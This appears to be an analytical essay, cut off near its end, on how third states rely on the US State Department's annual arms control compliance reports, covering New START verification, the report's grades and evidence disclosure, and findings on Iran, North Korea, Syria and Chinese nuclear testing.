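# Public national compliance reports as a source of assurance for third states

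## Why outsiders depend on what the parties publish

A compliance report is a government's published judgment of whether states, itself included, are keeping their arms control agreements. The best known is the U.S. State Department's annual *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*. The 2025 edition is 51 pages long and covers nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, beginning with U.S. conduct and then moving to other countries. American officials write the report for Congress, but foreign governments read it too, and they have few other published sources on compliance with some of the agreements it covers.

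Under an agreement between two powers, each party usually watches the other with its own satellites and, if the terms allow, its own inspectors. When one suspects cheating, its diplomats raise the matter in a closed meeting. Countries that would be in danger if the agreement collapsed cannot attend that meeting or see the satellite pictures. They learn only what one party or the other chooses to release, which may be a paragraph in an annual report or a remark by a foreign minister.

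A third state is a country that is affected by an agreement between two others but is not a party to it. Third states to the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow include Poland and Japan, which are U.S. allies; China, a U.S. rival with its own nuclear arsenal; and Brazil, which is neither an ally nor a nuclear-armed rival. All of them have something at stake. *The Aftermath*, a February 2026 analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if the two countries loaded their missiles and bombers to capacity. The federation thinks that is very unlikely, but it expects even smaller increases to make it harder to persuade China to drop its opposition to limits on its own forces.

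What a third state needs is assurance, meaning justified confidence that the parties are keeping the agreement. "Justified" matters here. A government that believes a treaty is holding because it likes one of the parties has confidence without assurance, even if it turns out to be right. (Diplomats also speak of "security assurances", which are promises to protect an ally and a different thing altogether.)

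### How two parties check each other

Verification means collecting information about what the other side does and comparing it with what an agreement requires. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), by the US Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists two benefits of monitoring: early warning of attempts to evade the terms, and a better picture of the size and operations of the other side's forces.

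The basic monitoring tools are national technical means, a state's own equipment. They include satellites and receivers that pick up telemetry, the radio data a missile sends back during a test flight. A state can use them without permission from the country being observed, and much of what they can do is secret.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons from February 2011 until it expired in February 2026, shows the limits of satellite monitoring. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the 1991 START treaty assigned a set number of warheads to each launcher, so counting launchers gave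 a ceiling for warheads. New START capped the warheads themselves, and checking their number required on-site inspections.

The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Annual Implementation Report* (2025) describes how each side's warhead declarations were checked. Twice a year, each side declared its total of deployed warheads and how many were at each missile or submarine base. Between declarations, it notified the other side whenever a missile went into or out of deployment. When inspectors arrived at a base, the hosts told them how many reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads down through the atmosphere) were on each missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. They could do this for only a small sample, up to ten missiles a year, but the State Department argues that the risk of exposure could also deter false declarations.

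Verification under New START ran entirely between two governments. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, New START's formal text, barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means or hiding treaty-limited weapons from them, with exceptions for customary cover at missile bases and for shelters against the weather. Each party could inspect the other, and the two took disputes to their own Bilateral Consultative Commission. The treaty gave no other country a right to inspect, receive the data or attend the commission, and it restricted what the parties themselves could publish.

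### What an international inspectorate changes

Some agreements have an international body check compliance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which belongs to its member states collectively. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for the treaty banning chemical weapons.

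International inspections make a large difference to countries outside a dispute because they provide a source other than the parties themselves. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, and the OPCW verified the destruction, so a government in Jakarta or Nairobi can believe it without taking Washington's word. The U.S. State Department also relies on inspectorates when it judges other countries. Its 2025 discussion of North Korea cites the IAEA's observation that the reactor at Yongbyon stopped running from mid-August to mid-October 2024, long enough to refuel. Anyone who distrusts the American interpretation can check the observation with the IAEA.

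An international inspectorate cannot give outsiders complete assurance, because it sees only what its access rights allow, and those rights vary. In 1997 the IAEA drew up a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, to widen its access and strengthen its ability to rule out undeclared nuclear material. By the end of 2024 the protocol was in force for 142 states and for Euratom, the European nuclear body, but some states remained outside it, and three had not even brought the basic safeguards agreement into force. Even so, an inspectorate gives outsiders a source that is neither the accuser nor the accused, which New START lacked.

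Nuclear powers have an obvious motive for keeping inspection results confidential, because inspectors who count warheads on missiles learn things that neither government wants a third country to know. This secrecy mainly disadvantages third countries, which have to depend on what the parties publish.

### Reports written for Congress

Outsiders to New START had no inspectorate's conclusions to consult, so they depended on the parties' statements. The fullest of these were American compliance reports. US law requires the President to send Congress a general compliance report each year. The Senate required a separate annual report on New START as a condition of approving the treaty in 2010.

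Congress wanted these documents for its own reasons, and the assurance they give foreigners is a side effect. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) points out that the Senate decides whether to consent to treaties and that Congress pays for the agencies that monitor them. A senator who has to defend a treaty, or wants to get rid of it, needs to know whether the other side is cheating.

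This shows in what the New START report covers. The Senate's condition asks for five things:

- details of each side's reductions;
- a certification that Russia is complying, or a discussion of how it is not;
- a certification that the methods for converting or eliminating weapons leave no ambiguity that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or an account of the problem cases;
- an assessment of how well the transparency measures work;
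- an assessment of whether a strategic imbalance endangers the national security interests of the United States.

In January 2025 the US State Department told the Senate that it could not certify Russian compliance, but it did not determine that Russia's noncompliance threatened US national security interests. The Polish or South Korean defence ministry would have wanted to know whether the noncompliance threatened its own country, but the Senate had not asked about that.

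The public version of a compliance report may also omit some of the department's findings and other conclusions, which then appear only in a classified annex that third states and the public do not see. If the public version does not mention a problem, a foreign reader cannot tell whether there was no problem or whether the discussion of it is classified.

### Three things a third state may want to know

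A government that has to plan its own defences needs to ask something more specific than whether a treaty is "working". It may want to know whether a breach has occurred or whether the parties are hiding one, or it may care mostly about whether both sides still observe the treaty's main limits. The answers can differ, and the last years of New START show how much each of them depended on what Washington and Moscow chose to publish.

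While Russia and the United States were sharing data under New START, outsiders at least had totals. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* lists 1,474 deployed Russian warheads as of 1 March 2022, 76 below the cap. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. Russia kept saying, in public and in private, that it was observing the central limits. For 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had done nothing large-scale above the limits, but thought that it had probably been close to the warhead cap for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time.

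The State Department called its suspicion that Russia had too many warheads a "compliance concern", its term for a suspected breach where factual or legal doubt prevents a determination. It used "violation", which means conduct it has determined to be contrary to a binding agreement, only for things it could be sure of, such as Russia's refusal to admit inspectors or hand over data. The distinction is careful, but it does not help a third state decide whether Russia had too many warheads. The American suspicion rested on national technical means and not on inspections, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, and the State Department put its further information in the classified annex. A third state with good satellites could have counted silos, but it would have had the same difficulty as the Americans in counting the warheads inside the missiles.

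Concealment by both parties is harder for outsiders to detect because the published reports are themselves in doubt. A state that breaches a treaty has reason to hide it, and the other party may also keep quiet to protect an intelligence source, settle the matter privately, or save a treaty it still finds useful. A report that omits a breach for such reasons looks the same as one with no breach to record. Under New START after 2023, this was probably a minor worry about Russian conduct, since relations were very poor and the United States was publishing accusations every year. It would be a larger worry between two governments on good terms that had both staked something on their deal's success. Even in the bad years, outsiders had to take American conduct largely on trust. The U.S. State Department declared the United States in full compliance with the central limits while the United States,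 too, was withholding its data and keeping inspectors out.

Whether an agreement still holds depends only partly on whether anyone has broken it. New START survived for three years after Russia stopped carrying out its verification provisions, and both governments said they respected the central limits. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 because its term ran out, without any final breach. Other countries then wanted to know whether the limits still held. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told his parliament on 11 February that Russia was still respecting them and had reason to believe the United States would do so for the foreseeable future. Six days later, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, was asked whether the two sides were quietly keeping to the old limits. He said, "I know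 of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster.

Both men may have been telling the truth. Russia could keep to the limits unilaterally, and the United States could stay under them for the time being without having agreed to anything. But such restraint can end at any time without notice, while even an informal understanding would give each side some reason to warn the other. A government in Beijing, London or Tokyo would plan differently in the two cases, but the public evidence was two officials' remarks. Some governments also receive private briefings, though these are still one party's account. Liang reports that on 6 February the State Department briefed diplomats from China, Russia and certain US allies on the main points of a speech that an American official gave in Geneva that day.

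The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Unless the two governments let someone else check, other countries will have to rely on the governments' own accounts of whether they are keeping the agreement.

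## How the US report is made

Section 2593a of title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Annual Report to Congress*, requires the President to send the compliance report to six congressional committees, three in each chamber, by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares the report and must consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officer, but only the Director of National Intelligence has to agree to it. A 1998 law introduced the requirement for the intelligence chief's agreement, at a time when Congress was merging the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate body, into the State Department. Before that, the agency's head was responsible for the report and only had to consult the intelligence chief.

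This rule gives foreign readers some reassurance because it puts a second institution, with its own reputation to protect, between the diplomats and the published report. However, the diplomats and that institution belong to the same government.

Congress requires the President to report more than the public edition contains. The President must set out the government's arms control objectives for the coming year, describe current negotiations, and assess how well the United States and other countries keep their agreements. Where another country's compliance is in question, he must describe the issue and the efforts to resolve it, assess any damage to US interests, and recommend remedies. The 2025 public edition has no section on objectives or negotiations, and its country entries have no heading for damage. Congress may receive that material in classified form or in other documents. An allied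 defence ministry would find the damage assessment especially useful, because it would show whether American officials regard a breach as a military danger or an administrative lapse.

Another clause requires each edition to discuss every significant question raised in earlier editions since 1995, until the government has resolved the question and told Congress how. This probably explains entries like the 2025 one on Burma, in which the U.S. State Department concludes that the evidence does not support a finding that Burma violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, reports no new concerns, and refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for the old ones. A country's reappearance in the report therefore does not mean that there is new information about it.

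### From intelligence to a public text

The U.S. State Department says it bases its findings on five kinds of information: intelligence, cooperative verification (such as inspections and data exchanges), open sources, diplomatic contacts, and whatever the accused country has provided. Intelligence agencies supply the underlying facts. For the 2025 edition, the department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led the work of comparing those facts with the exact wording of each obligation.

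Some of the report's sources can be identified from its text. The North Korean entry draws on state media photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a uranium enrichment plant in September 2024. The department used Russia's annual declarations for the entry on Russian biological weapons. Those declarations have consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about the country's biodefence research. Intelligence is harder to identify because it usually appears only as a sentence beginning "The United States assesses".

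The intelligence goes into two classified annexes, one SECRET and one TOP SECRET. The U.S. Code requires the report to summarise in detail, "at least in classified annexes", what the intelligence agencies know and conclude about possible breaches by other countries. Members of Congress can therefore compare a finding with the evidence for it, while foreign readers usually get only the finding and a short explanation. Several chapters of the public text include a notice that more information "may be provided at a higher classification".

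### The grades

Alongside "violation" and "compliance concern", the U.S. State Department has a parallel pair of grades for promises that are not legally binding.

| Grade | When the department uses it | Example in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, or non-compliance | It has determined that a party's action or omission is contrary to a binding agreement | Russia, for an offensive biological weapons programme |
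| Compliance concern | It has reason to believe that a state may have breached a binding agreement in the reporting period, but the facts or the law remain uncertain | China, for military research on toxins |
| Non-adherence | It has determined that a state is not keeping a political commitment | North Korea, under its 2018 joint statement with the United States |
| Adherence concern | It has reason to suspect that a state is not keeping a political commitment, but doubt remains | China and Russia, on their promises not to test nuclear weapons |

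The department itself introduced the distinction between "compliance" and "adherence"; Congress used "adherence" for both kinds of promise in the statute. The difference matters legally because a violation can entitle other parties to remedies under international law. But the grade does not measure danger. A late data declaration can be graded a violation, while a suspected secret weapons programme may remain graded a concern for decades.

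The department also excludes findings that relate "solely to potential future compliance". If American officials think a country is preparing to break an agreement, they will not issue a finding about it. This protects countries from accusations about things they have not done, but it also makes the report a poor source of early warning.

The rule is less strict in practice than it sounds. In its 2025 finding on Iran and biological weapons, the department says Iran has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes and keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate research into a weapons capability. It adds that nobody knows whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to maintain that flexibility. Much of the finding concerns what Iran could do or might want to do, and the department treats it as a present concern.

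### One entry from start to finish

The 2025 entry on China and the Biological Weapons Convention follows the report's usual four headings. The first, "Finding", has two parts. One is a concern under Article I, which bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. In the other, on Article II, which requires countries to destroy old weapons stocks or divert them to peaceful use, the department says it lacks the information to determine whether China has eliminated the weapons programme it is thought to have once had.

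The second heading, "Conduct giving rise to compliance concerns", covers the alleged facts. The department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production sites in Beijing and Lingbao. China reportedly turned ricin, botulinum toxins and the agents of anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia into weapons. It has submitted the convention's politically binding annual declarations every year since 1989 without mentioning either site. The department adds that Chinese military research organisations are working on marine toxins, and that the declarations omit this research too.

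Some of the material under this heading concerns China's capabilities rather than its conduct. The department says that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, and that China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons. The second claim would apply to almost any country with trained biologists and internet access.

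The department also wrongly says that China signed the convention "in 1972", and dates production at the two sites to before then. China joined in November 1984, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the American entry itself gives 1984 as the year China became a party. The date matters legally because China could not breach the convention before joining it. If the programme did last until the late 1980s, however, China was in breach for several years after joining, though the department does not conclude this in its finding.

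Under the third heading, "Analysis of compliance concerns", the department applies the law to the facts. Article I's prohibition depends on purpose, so a laboratory may study a toxin to develop an antidote. Research "with potential applications" in weapons is therefore grounds for a concern but not for a finding of violation. On Article II, the department reasons that no available information shows China took the required steps. That is a fair reason to keep asking, but it puts the burden of proof on China, and it is hard for a state to prove that it destroyed something it has never admitted having.

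The entry's last section, "Efforts to resolve compliance concerns and next steps", is thin. In November 2024 the United States raised China's interest in toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents at a meeting of the chemical weapons treaty's members, and it promises to keep monitoring. The entry mentions no talks with China on the subject. Earlier editions gave more detail. According to The Washington Times (2021), that year's edition described a planned video meeting that Chinese officials missed, citing technical problems. The Washington Times (2022) reported a refusal for the second year in a row.

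Small changes in wording from year to year are easy to miss. In 2024 the department wrote that China "continued to engage" in activities with potential weapons applications, including "possible development of toxins for military purposes", as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). The 2025 finding is that China "previously engaged" in such activities, including "research of toxins for potential military purposes". The new wording sounds weaker because it puts the activities in the past and replaces "development" with "research", but the 2025 analysis dates toxin research to 2024. The department gives no reason for the change, so a foreign analyst cannot tell whether it reflects new intelligence, legal caution or careless editing.

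### The United States judges itself

Part I of the report covers American conduct in four pages and concludes that the United States remained in compliance with all its arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament obligations in 2024. It does not use the four headings that structure the country entries. The U.S. State Department covers biological weapons, for instance, in a single paragraph, stating that all US activities were consistent with the convention and mentioning its efforts at openness.

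Congress asked for a list of the substantive questions raised during the year about American conduct, and of any corrective action. Part I contains no such list. The department says only that when other countries have formally raised a "legitimate" concern, the United States has reviewed the matter carefully "to confirm" that it was in compliance. That wording leaves little room for a review to find noncompliance, and it lets the United States decide which complaints against it are legitimate.

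Other governments have their own complaints. The Russian Foreign Ministry answered a preliminary version of one edition with its own list of alleged American failings under New START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and several other agreements. Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, complained that every edition presents the United States as the only country that keeps its agreements (TASS's *Russian envoy blames US for destroying almost all arms control agreements*). Russia has as much interest in the outcome as the United States, so its list doesn't prove that the United States broke any agreement. But an outsider would be better off if the complaints and the American replies were printed side by side.

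The department's assessment of US compliance can depend on its accusation against the other side, as it does with New START. Both countries stopped sharing data and hosting inspectors. The department calls Russia's refusal a violation and the American refusal a lawful countermeasure, a step that would otherwise breach the treaty but that international law permits in response to an earlier breach. It says that the United States gave notice and that its response was proportionate and reversible. The argument is reasonable, and Russia did stop first. But the American refusal is lawful as a countermeasure only if the finding against Russia is right, and the same department made both judgments.

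Apart from the destruction of the US chemical stockpile, which international inspectors verified, most of Part I rests on the American government's word alone.

### Late, abridged and disputed editions

The 15 April deadline has often passed without a full public report. A notice of the U.S. State Department's 2010 edition is dated 29 July. The 2012 edition came out in August, and *Annual Compliance Report* (Spring and Dodge, 2012), an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called it "an exercise in ambiguity" and urged Congress to demand a more thorough one. In 2019 the department issued a shorter version in April and the full text on 22 August. In 2020 it issued a summary on 15 April (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*) and the full text on 23 June, according to The Washington Times (2020). The 2021 edition came out on the deadline (Bugos and Masterson, 2021,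 *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*).

None of these delays proves that a President broke the law, because the deadline is for delivery to Congress. The statute requires an unclassified text but sets no date for publishing it, and foreign governments have no legal claim to the report.

Under a 2015 amendment, if the President misses the April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send the congressional committees an assessment of other countries' conduct by 15 June. The assessment must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. It could be more independent than the President's report, since the Director would write it without the State Department, but it would not have to cover American conduct.

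Bugos (2019) reports in *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* that the short April 2019 version of the report caused a controversy in Congress over whether the administration had politicised intelligence about Iran and other countries. She does not identify the disputed passages or the people who objected, so her account establishes that there was a dispute but gives little evidence about who was right.

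The full August text contains two statements that a department determined to slant the report against Iran would be unlikely to have printed. The department said that Iran was not then carrying out the key activities needed to produce a nuclear device, and that the archive of Iranian nuclear documents seized by Israel had revealed no evidence of continuing weapons work. But it also suggested that Iran had kept the archive to help with a possible future decision to build weapons, and it promised to continue the administration's "maximum pressure campaign" against Tehran. Speculation about future decisions and advocacy of a policy are both out of place in a judgment of past conduct. Nor can the August text show that the April text, which was shorter and had caused the trouble, was free of bias.

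The intelligence chief's power to withhold agreement is meant to keep the report from being slanted. But the law does not require the department to publish dissents or mark sentences that the agencies disputed, so outsiders cannot tell from the text whether everyone accepted it readily or officials argued over it for weeks.

### New offices and a missing edition

The April 2025 edition, which covers conduct in 2024, is the latest publicly known as of early December 2026. No 2026 edition appears to have been published, nearly eight months after the deadline, and no official seems to have explained why. The administration may have sent Congress a report without publishing it, or may not have produced one. The duty has not lapsed, since the requirement was still in the U.S. Code in September 2026. If the President missed the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence had to send the committees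 a substitute by 15 June.

The United States has continued to make accusations without the report. In a speech in Geneva in February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, publicly accused China of having conducted nuclear explosive tests (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). A speech has no fixed grades and no set place for analysis.

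The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led work on the 2025 edition. In July 2025 the State Department merged it with the nonproliferation bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, under Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that the two bureaus had often been at odds and now worked together. Responsibility for the compliance report presumably moved to the merged bureau.

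The merger may speed up drafting, but it also gives one bureau conflicting jobs. DiNanno says the new bureau negotiates civil nuclear cooperation agreements, which he expects to be lucrative for American companies. If it also drafts the compliance report, the officials judging a country's nuclear record will work alongside colleagues trying to reach an agreement with that country. The report also depends heavily on trained personnel and organisational routines, because it has to track disputes back to 1995. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists both among the things the government has lost.

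The reorganisation also created a separate Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. According to DiNanno, its tasks include persuading other countries to treat American AI security as the "gold standard" and punishing adversaries for misusing AI. If the department ever has to judge whether China is keeping an agreement on AI, the officials with the most relevant expertise may well be those whose job is to promote the American approach.

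## How much evidence national assessments disclose

In the public text, which is all that a third state has, the evidence for a finding ranges from a reference to an inspector's report to nothing at all. Four levels of disclosure are enough to sort the findings:

1. a bare judgment, in which the government states its conclusion and stops;
2. described conduct, in which it says what the accused country did, perhaps with places and dates, but not how it knows;
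3. a source the reader can look up, such as an inspectorate's report or the accused country's own declaration;
4. raw data the reader can re-analyse, such as seismic recordings or laboratory measurements, from which a foreign specialist might reach a different answer.

The scale measures how much an outsider can check, not whether the claim is true. American officials may have excellent evidence for a bare judgment, and inspectors can make mistakes. Most entries contain claims at more than one level, so the table below grades the claim that each finding in the U.S. State Department's 2025 edition mainly depends on.

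| Entry | Main claim | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan, conventional forces | They did not send other European and Central Asian states their annual military data | Source the reader can look up |
| Iran, nuclear | It did not answer inspectors' questions or send them design information | Source the reader can look up |
| Syria, nuclear | It built a reactor without declaring it | Source the reader can look up |
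| China, biological | It hid an old weapons programme and does military research on toxins | Described conduct, with a source for the gaps in its declarations |
| Russia, biological | It kept the Soviet weapons programme going | Described conduct, with a source for the Soviet past |
| North Korea, biological | It has an offensive weapons programme | Bare judgment, with some described capabilities |
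| China and Russia, nuclear testing | They may not be keeping their promises not to test | Bare judgment, with a reference to earlier editions |

None of these entries offers raw data.

### What a reader can check in the 2025 edition

The nuclear accusation against Iran is the best documented of the serious ones. The U.S. State Department finds Iran in violation of its duty to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and nuclear accounting, and gives three grounds. Iran had not adequately explained the processed uranium particles that inspectors found at two undeclared sites, Turquzabad and Varamin. It had not accounted for a discrepancy of about 30 kilograms of natural uranium connected with experiments between 1995 and 2000. It had also refused to send early design information for new nuclear facilities. All three grounds come from IAEA reporting, and the department also prints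 some of Iran's replies, including its March 2024 statement that it had declared all its nuclear material and activities, so a foreign analyst can compare the two and judge whether the American summary is fair.

The United States still draws the legal conclusion itself. The State Department explained in the short April 2019 edition that the IAEA does not decide whether a country has broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because that is a question for the treaty's members. A third state can therefore accept the inspectors' facts but disagree with the United States about their legal significance.

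In the Iranian entry, the department gives no source for its assessment that Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024, which is the claim a neighbouring government would care about most. The entry does repeat the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 182.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors can measure uranium, but only intelligence is likely to show whether engineers are secretly designing a bomb.

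The department has changed the wording of that judgment without explaining why. Kuramitsu (2024), in *U.S. Reports on Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, quotes the previous edition as concluding that Iran was not undertaking the key activities "necessary to produce a testable nuclear device". In 2025 the department said only that Iran was not manufacturing a weapon, and added that Iran had done things that left it better placed to produce one. The newer statement seems to rule out less, since a country can do a good deal of design work before it manufactures anything. But American lawyers read "manufacture" in the treaty as covering more than final assembly, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

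Syria's entry also depends on the IAEA, which concluded in 2011 that the building Israel bombed at al-Kibar in 2007 was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. But readers can consult an inspectorate's report only if the inspectorate releases it. The U.S. State Department (2024) recorded that the IAEA's board had agreed, at American request, to publish the latest report on Syria, the first made public since 2014. In the years between, the public had to rely on governments' accounts of the annual updates. The request did not require Washington to reveal any secret sources, and it let anyone check the claim about Syria's lack of cooperation.

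By contrast, the biological entry on North Korea discloses little evidence. The department gives it the most serious grade, a violation, and states that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive BW program" ("BW" means biological weapons). It names no laboratory, agent, test or date of production. The two details a reader can look up are that North Korea's State Academy of Sciences has reported work with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique used in laboratories worldwide, and that in 1990 the country declared under the Biological Weapons Convention that it had nothing relevant to report. Neither shows that it has a weapons programme. In the analysis section, the department asserts the violation and quotes the convention but does not connect any particular activity to any particular article.

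The U.S. State Department (2023) judged that North Korea could "probably" make germs and toxins for its armed forces in "sufficient quantities". In 2024 and 2025, it wrote that North Korea "has the capability to produce biological agents for military purposes". The newer wording is firmer without "probably", but it also claims less because it no longer mentions "sufficient quantities". The department does not explain this revision either.

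China's biological entry falls between the Iranian and North Korean cases. The convention's annual declarations go to its member states, of which there were 186 at the end of 2024, so almost any government can confirm that China's do not mention the suspected production sites in Beijing and Lingbao. But the omission is incriminating only if the sites did make weapons, and the department supports that claim only with "historical information" and qualifies it with "reportedly". The entry on Russia has the same gap. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, and the Russian defence minister publicly endorsed the renovation of a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad in 2021. Neither fact establishes what scientists do at the institute now, and the claim that their work is part of an active weapons programme is an American assessment.

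Some of the missing sources could hardly be secret. In its entry on Iran and biological weapons, the department says that "open source reports" describe work at military-linked universities on bioregulators, substances that control processes in the body, but it cites none of these reports. Citing them would have moved the claim up a level without endangering anyone.

The easiest findings to check concern the Vienna Document, under which states from North America to Central Asia exchange information about their armed forces. The department says that Uzbekistan last sent its annual data in February 2003 and that Armenia's most recent figures describe its forces on 1 January 2020. Every participating state was supposed to receive those figures, so each can check its own files. For Kyrgyzstan, the department names three military exercises that the government did not notify, and cites press releases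 from the Russian-led alliance that held them. These lapses are minor compared with a biological weapons programme. A third state that checked whatever it could in the 2025 edition would learn that American officials accurately record late submissions and, by using the IAEA's reports, whether they summarise inspectors' findings accurately, but it would learn much less about the quality of their intelligence on secret weapons.

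### The wording on Chinese nuclear tests

Even after years of reports, a reader may have little evidence for judging an accusation, as with the claim that China secretly tests nuclear weapons. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and the treaty is not in force. China has also made a political commitment not to test. The United States judges that commitment by its "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. The standard permits subcritical experiments, which the United States itself conducts. In these experiments, scientists shock nuclear material with ordinary explosives, but the chain reaction dies out.

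Even the zero-yield standard for nuclear testing is in some dispute. *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control*, a 2020 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as neither internationally agreed nor legally binding. The Arms Control Association holds that all the countries that negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty understood it to ban supercritical explosions of any size.

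The State Department classified its entire section on testing in 2018 but disclosed much more the next year, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) shows by comparing the two editions. The August 2019 text said that "China probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018." That could be true even if China was keeping its promise, because "tests or experiments" includes subcritical work that the American standard allows. In the formal finding, the department said only that China's activities "raise questions". It was much more direct about Russia, which it said had conducted tests "that have created nuclear yield".

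In 2019 the department cited a speech that Robert Ashley, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, had given three months earlier. He spoke of possible preparations to use China's Lop Nur test site all year and of chambers for containing explosions. Anyone can look up the speech, but it came from another part of the American government, and a citation is more useful to a third state when the accuser does not control the source.

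By 2020 the department was making a weaker claim, though it listed more suspicious activities. It again mentioned the year-round preparations and the chambers, and added extensive excavation at Lop Nur and the blocking of data from monitoring stations. It no longer wrote "probably", and in the full text it wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility that China could have conducted activities" inconsistent with its promise. A government can say that about almost any closed military site, because ruling something out requires access to the site, which the United States did not have.

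Readers interpreted the report's passage on Lop Nur differently. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, corrected early news stories by pointing out that the United States had not concluded that China carried out a secret test or broke any commitment on testing. The Hindu reported that the State Department had provided no evidence of a low-yield test. The Dispatch (2020), an American magazine, called the passage perhaps the most intriguing in the report and described the report as an overview of how dangerous nations were developing the deadliest weapons. A CSIS analyst found nothing "dispositive" in the public observations about Lop Nur but allowed that the classified version might contain firmer proof.

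One item on the 2020 list, the department's claim that China was "blocking" data from monitoring stations, could be checked independently, against data that the accusing government does not control. The stations belong to an international network, and the test ban organisation that runs it knew when their data had stopped. Kimball reports that the organisation's spokeswoman confirmed the interruption but gave a different cause. Transmission stopped in 2018 after the stations finished their testing and certification, and it resumed from all five in August 2019, once the organisation had agreed contracts with the Chinese operators. The department was right that the data had stopped, but the word "blocking" implied a motive that the organisation did not support. A slow contract negotiation could still conceivably have suited Beijing.

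The 2021 edition no longer listed the station data, the excavation or the containment chambers among its reasons for concern. Bugos and Masterson quote the remaining reasons, which were "possible preparation to operate its Lop Nur test site year-round" and a lack of transparency. They also note that the department did not repeat its 2019 claim that China had probably carried out tests or experiments. The department may have accepted the correction about the stations without saying so.

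After that, the public text became short and nearly identical from year to year. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the U.S. State Department identified no new Chinese issue in 2022 and said that its concerns about Lop Nur remained. In 2023 the department wrote that it had identified no new issue "for this unclassified section of the Compliance Report". The 2024 and 2025 editions contain nearly the same sentence, again limited to the unclassified report, and refer readers to previous years for background. The 2024 edition also mentioned that American officials had pressed China for more openness at a meeting in November 2023, but there was no such meeting to report in 2025.

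A change of president cannot explain all of this, because the largest retreat, from "probably" to "cannot rule out", came between two editions published under the first Trump administration. The intelligence may have looked weaker on a second reading, or officials may have decided to keep the stronger material in the annexes. The limiting phrase about the unclassified text is consistent with either explanation.

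"No new issues" also falls far short of a clean finding, which is a published statement that a country is in compliance. The department repeated its concern about China in every edition, with less and less evidence to support it. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, in the year that the 2021 edition covers. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the department did not mention such a test in its April 2025 report, and that it is unclear when American officials came to believe one had taken place.

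### Why the evidence stays secret

The day after the full 2020 edition came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the department for making serious accusations without public proof. The department had neither directly accused China of low-yield tests nor presented evidence of any, and it had left the details to a classified annex. It asserted that Russian experiments had produced a nuclear yield, but said in the next sentence that it did not know how many such experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019.

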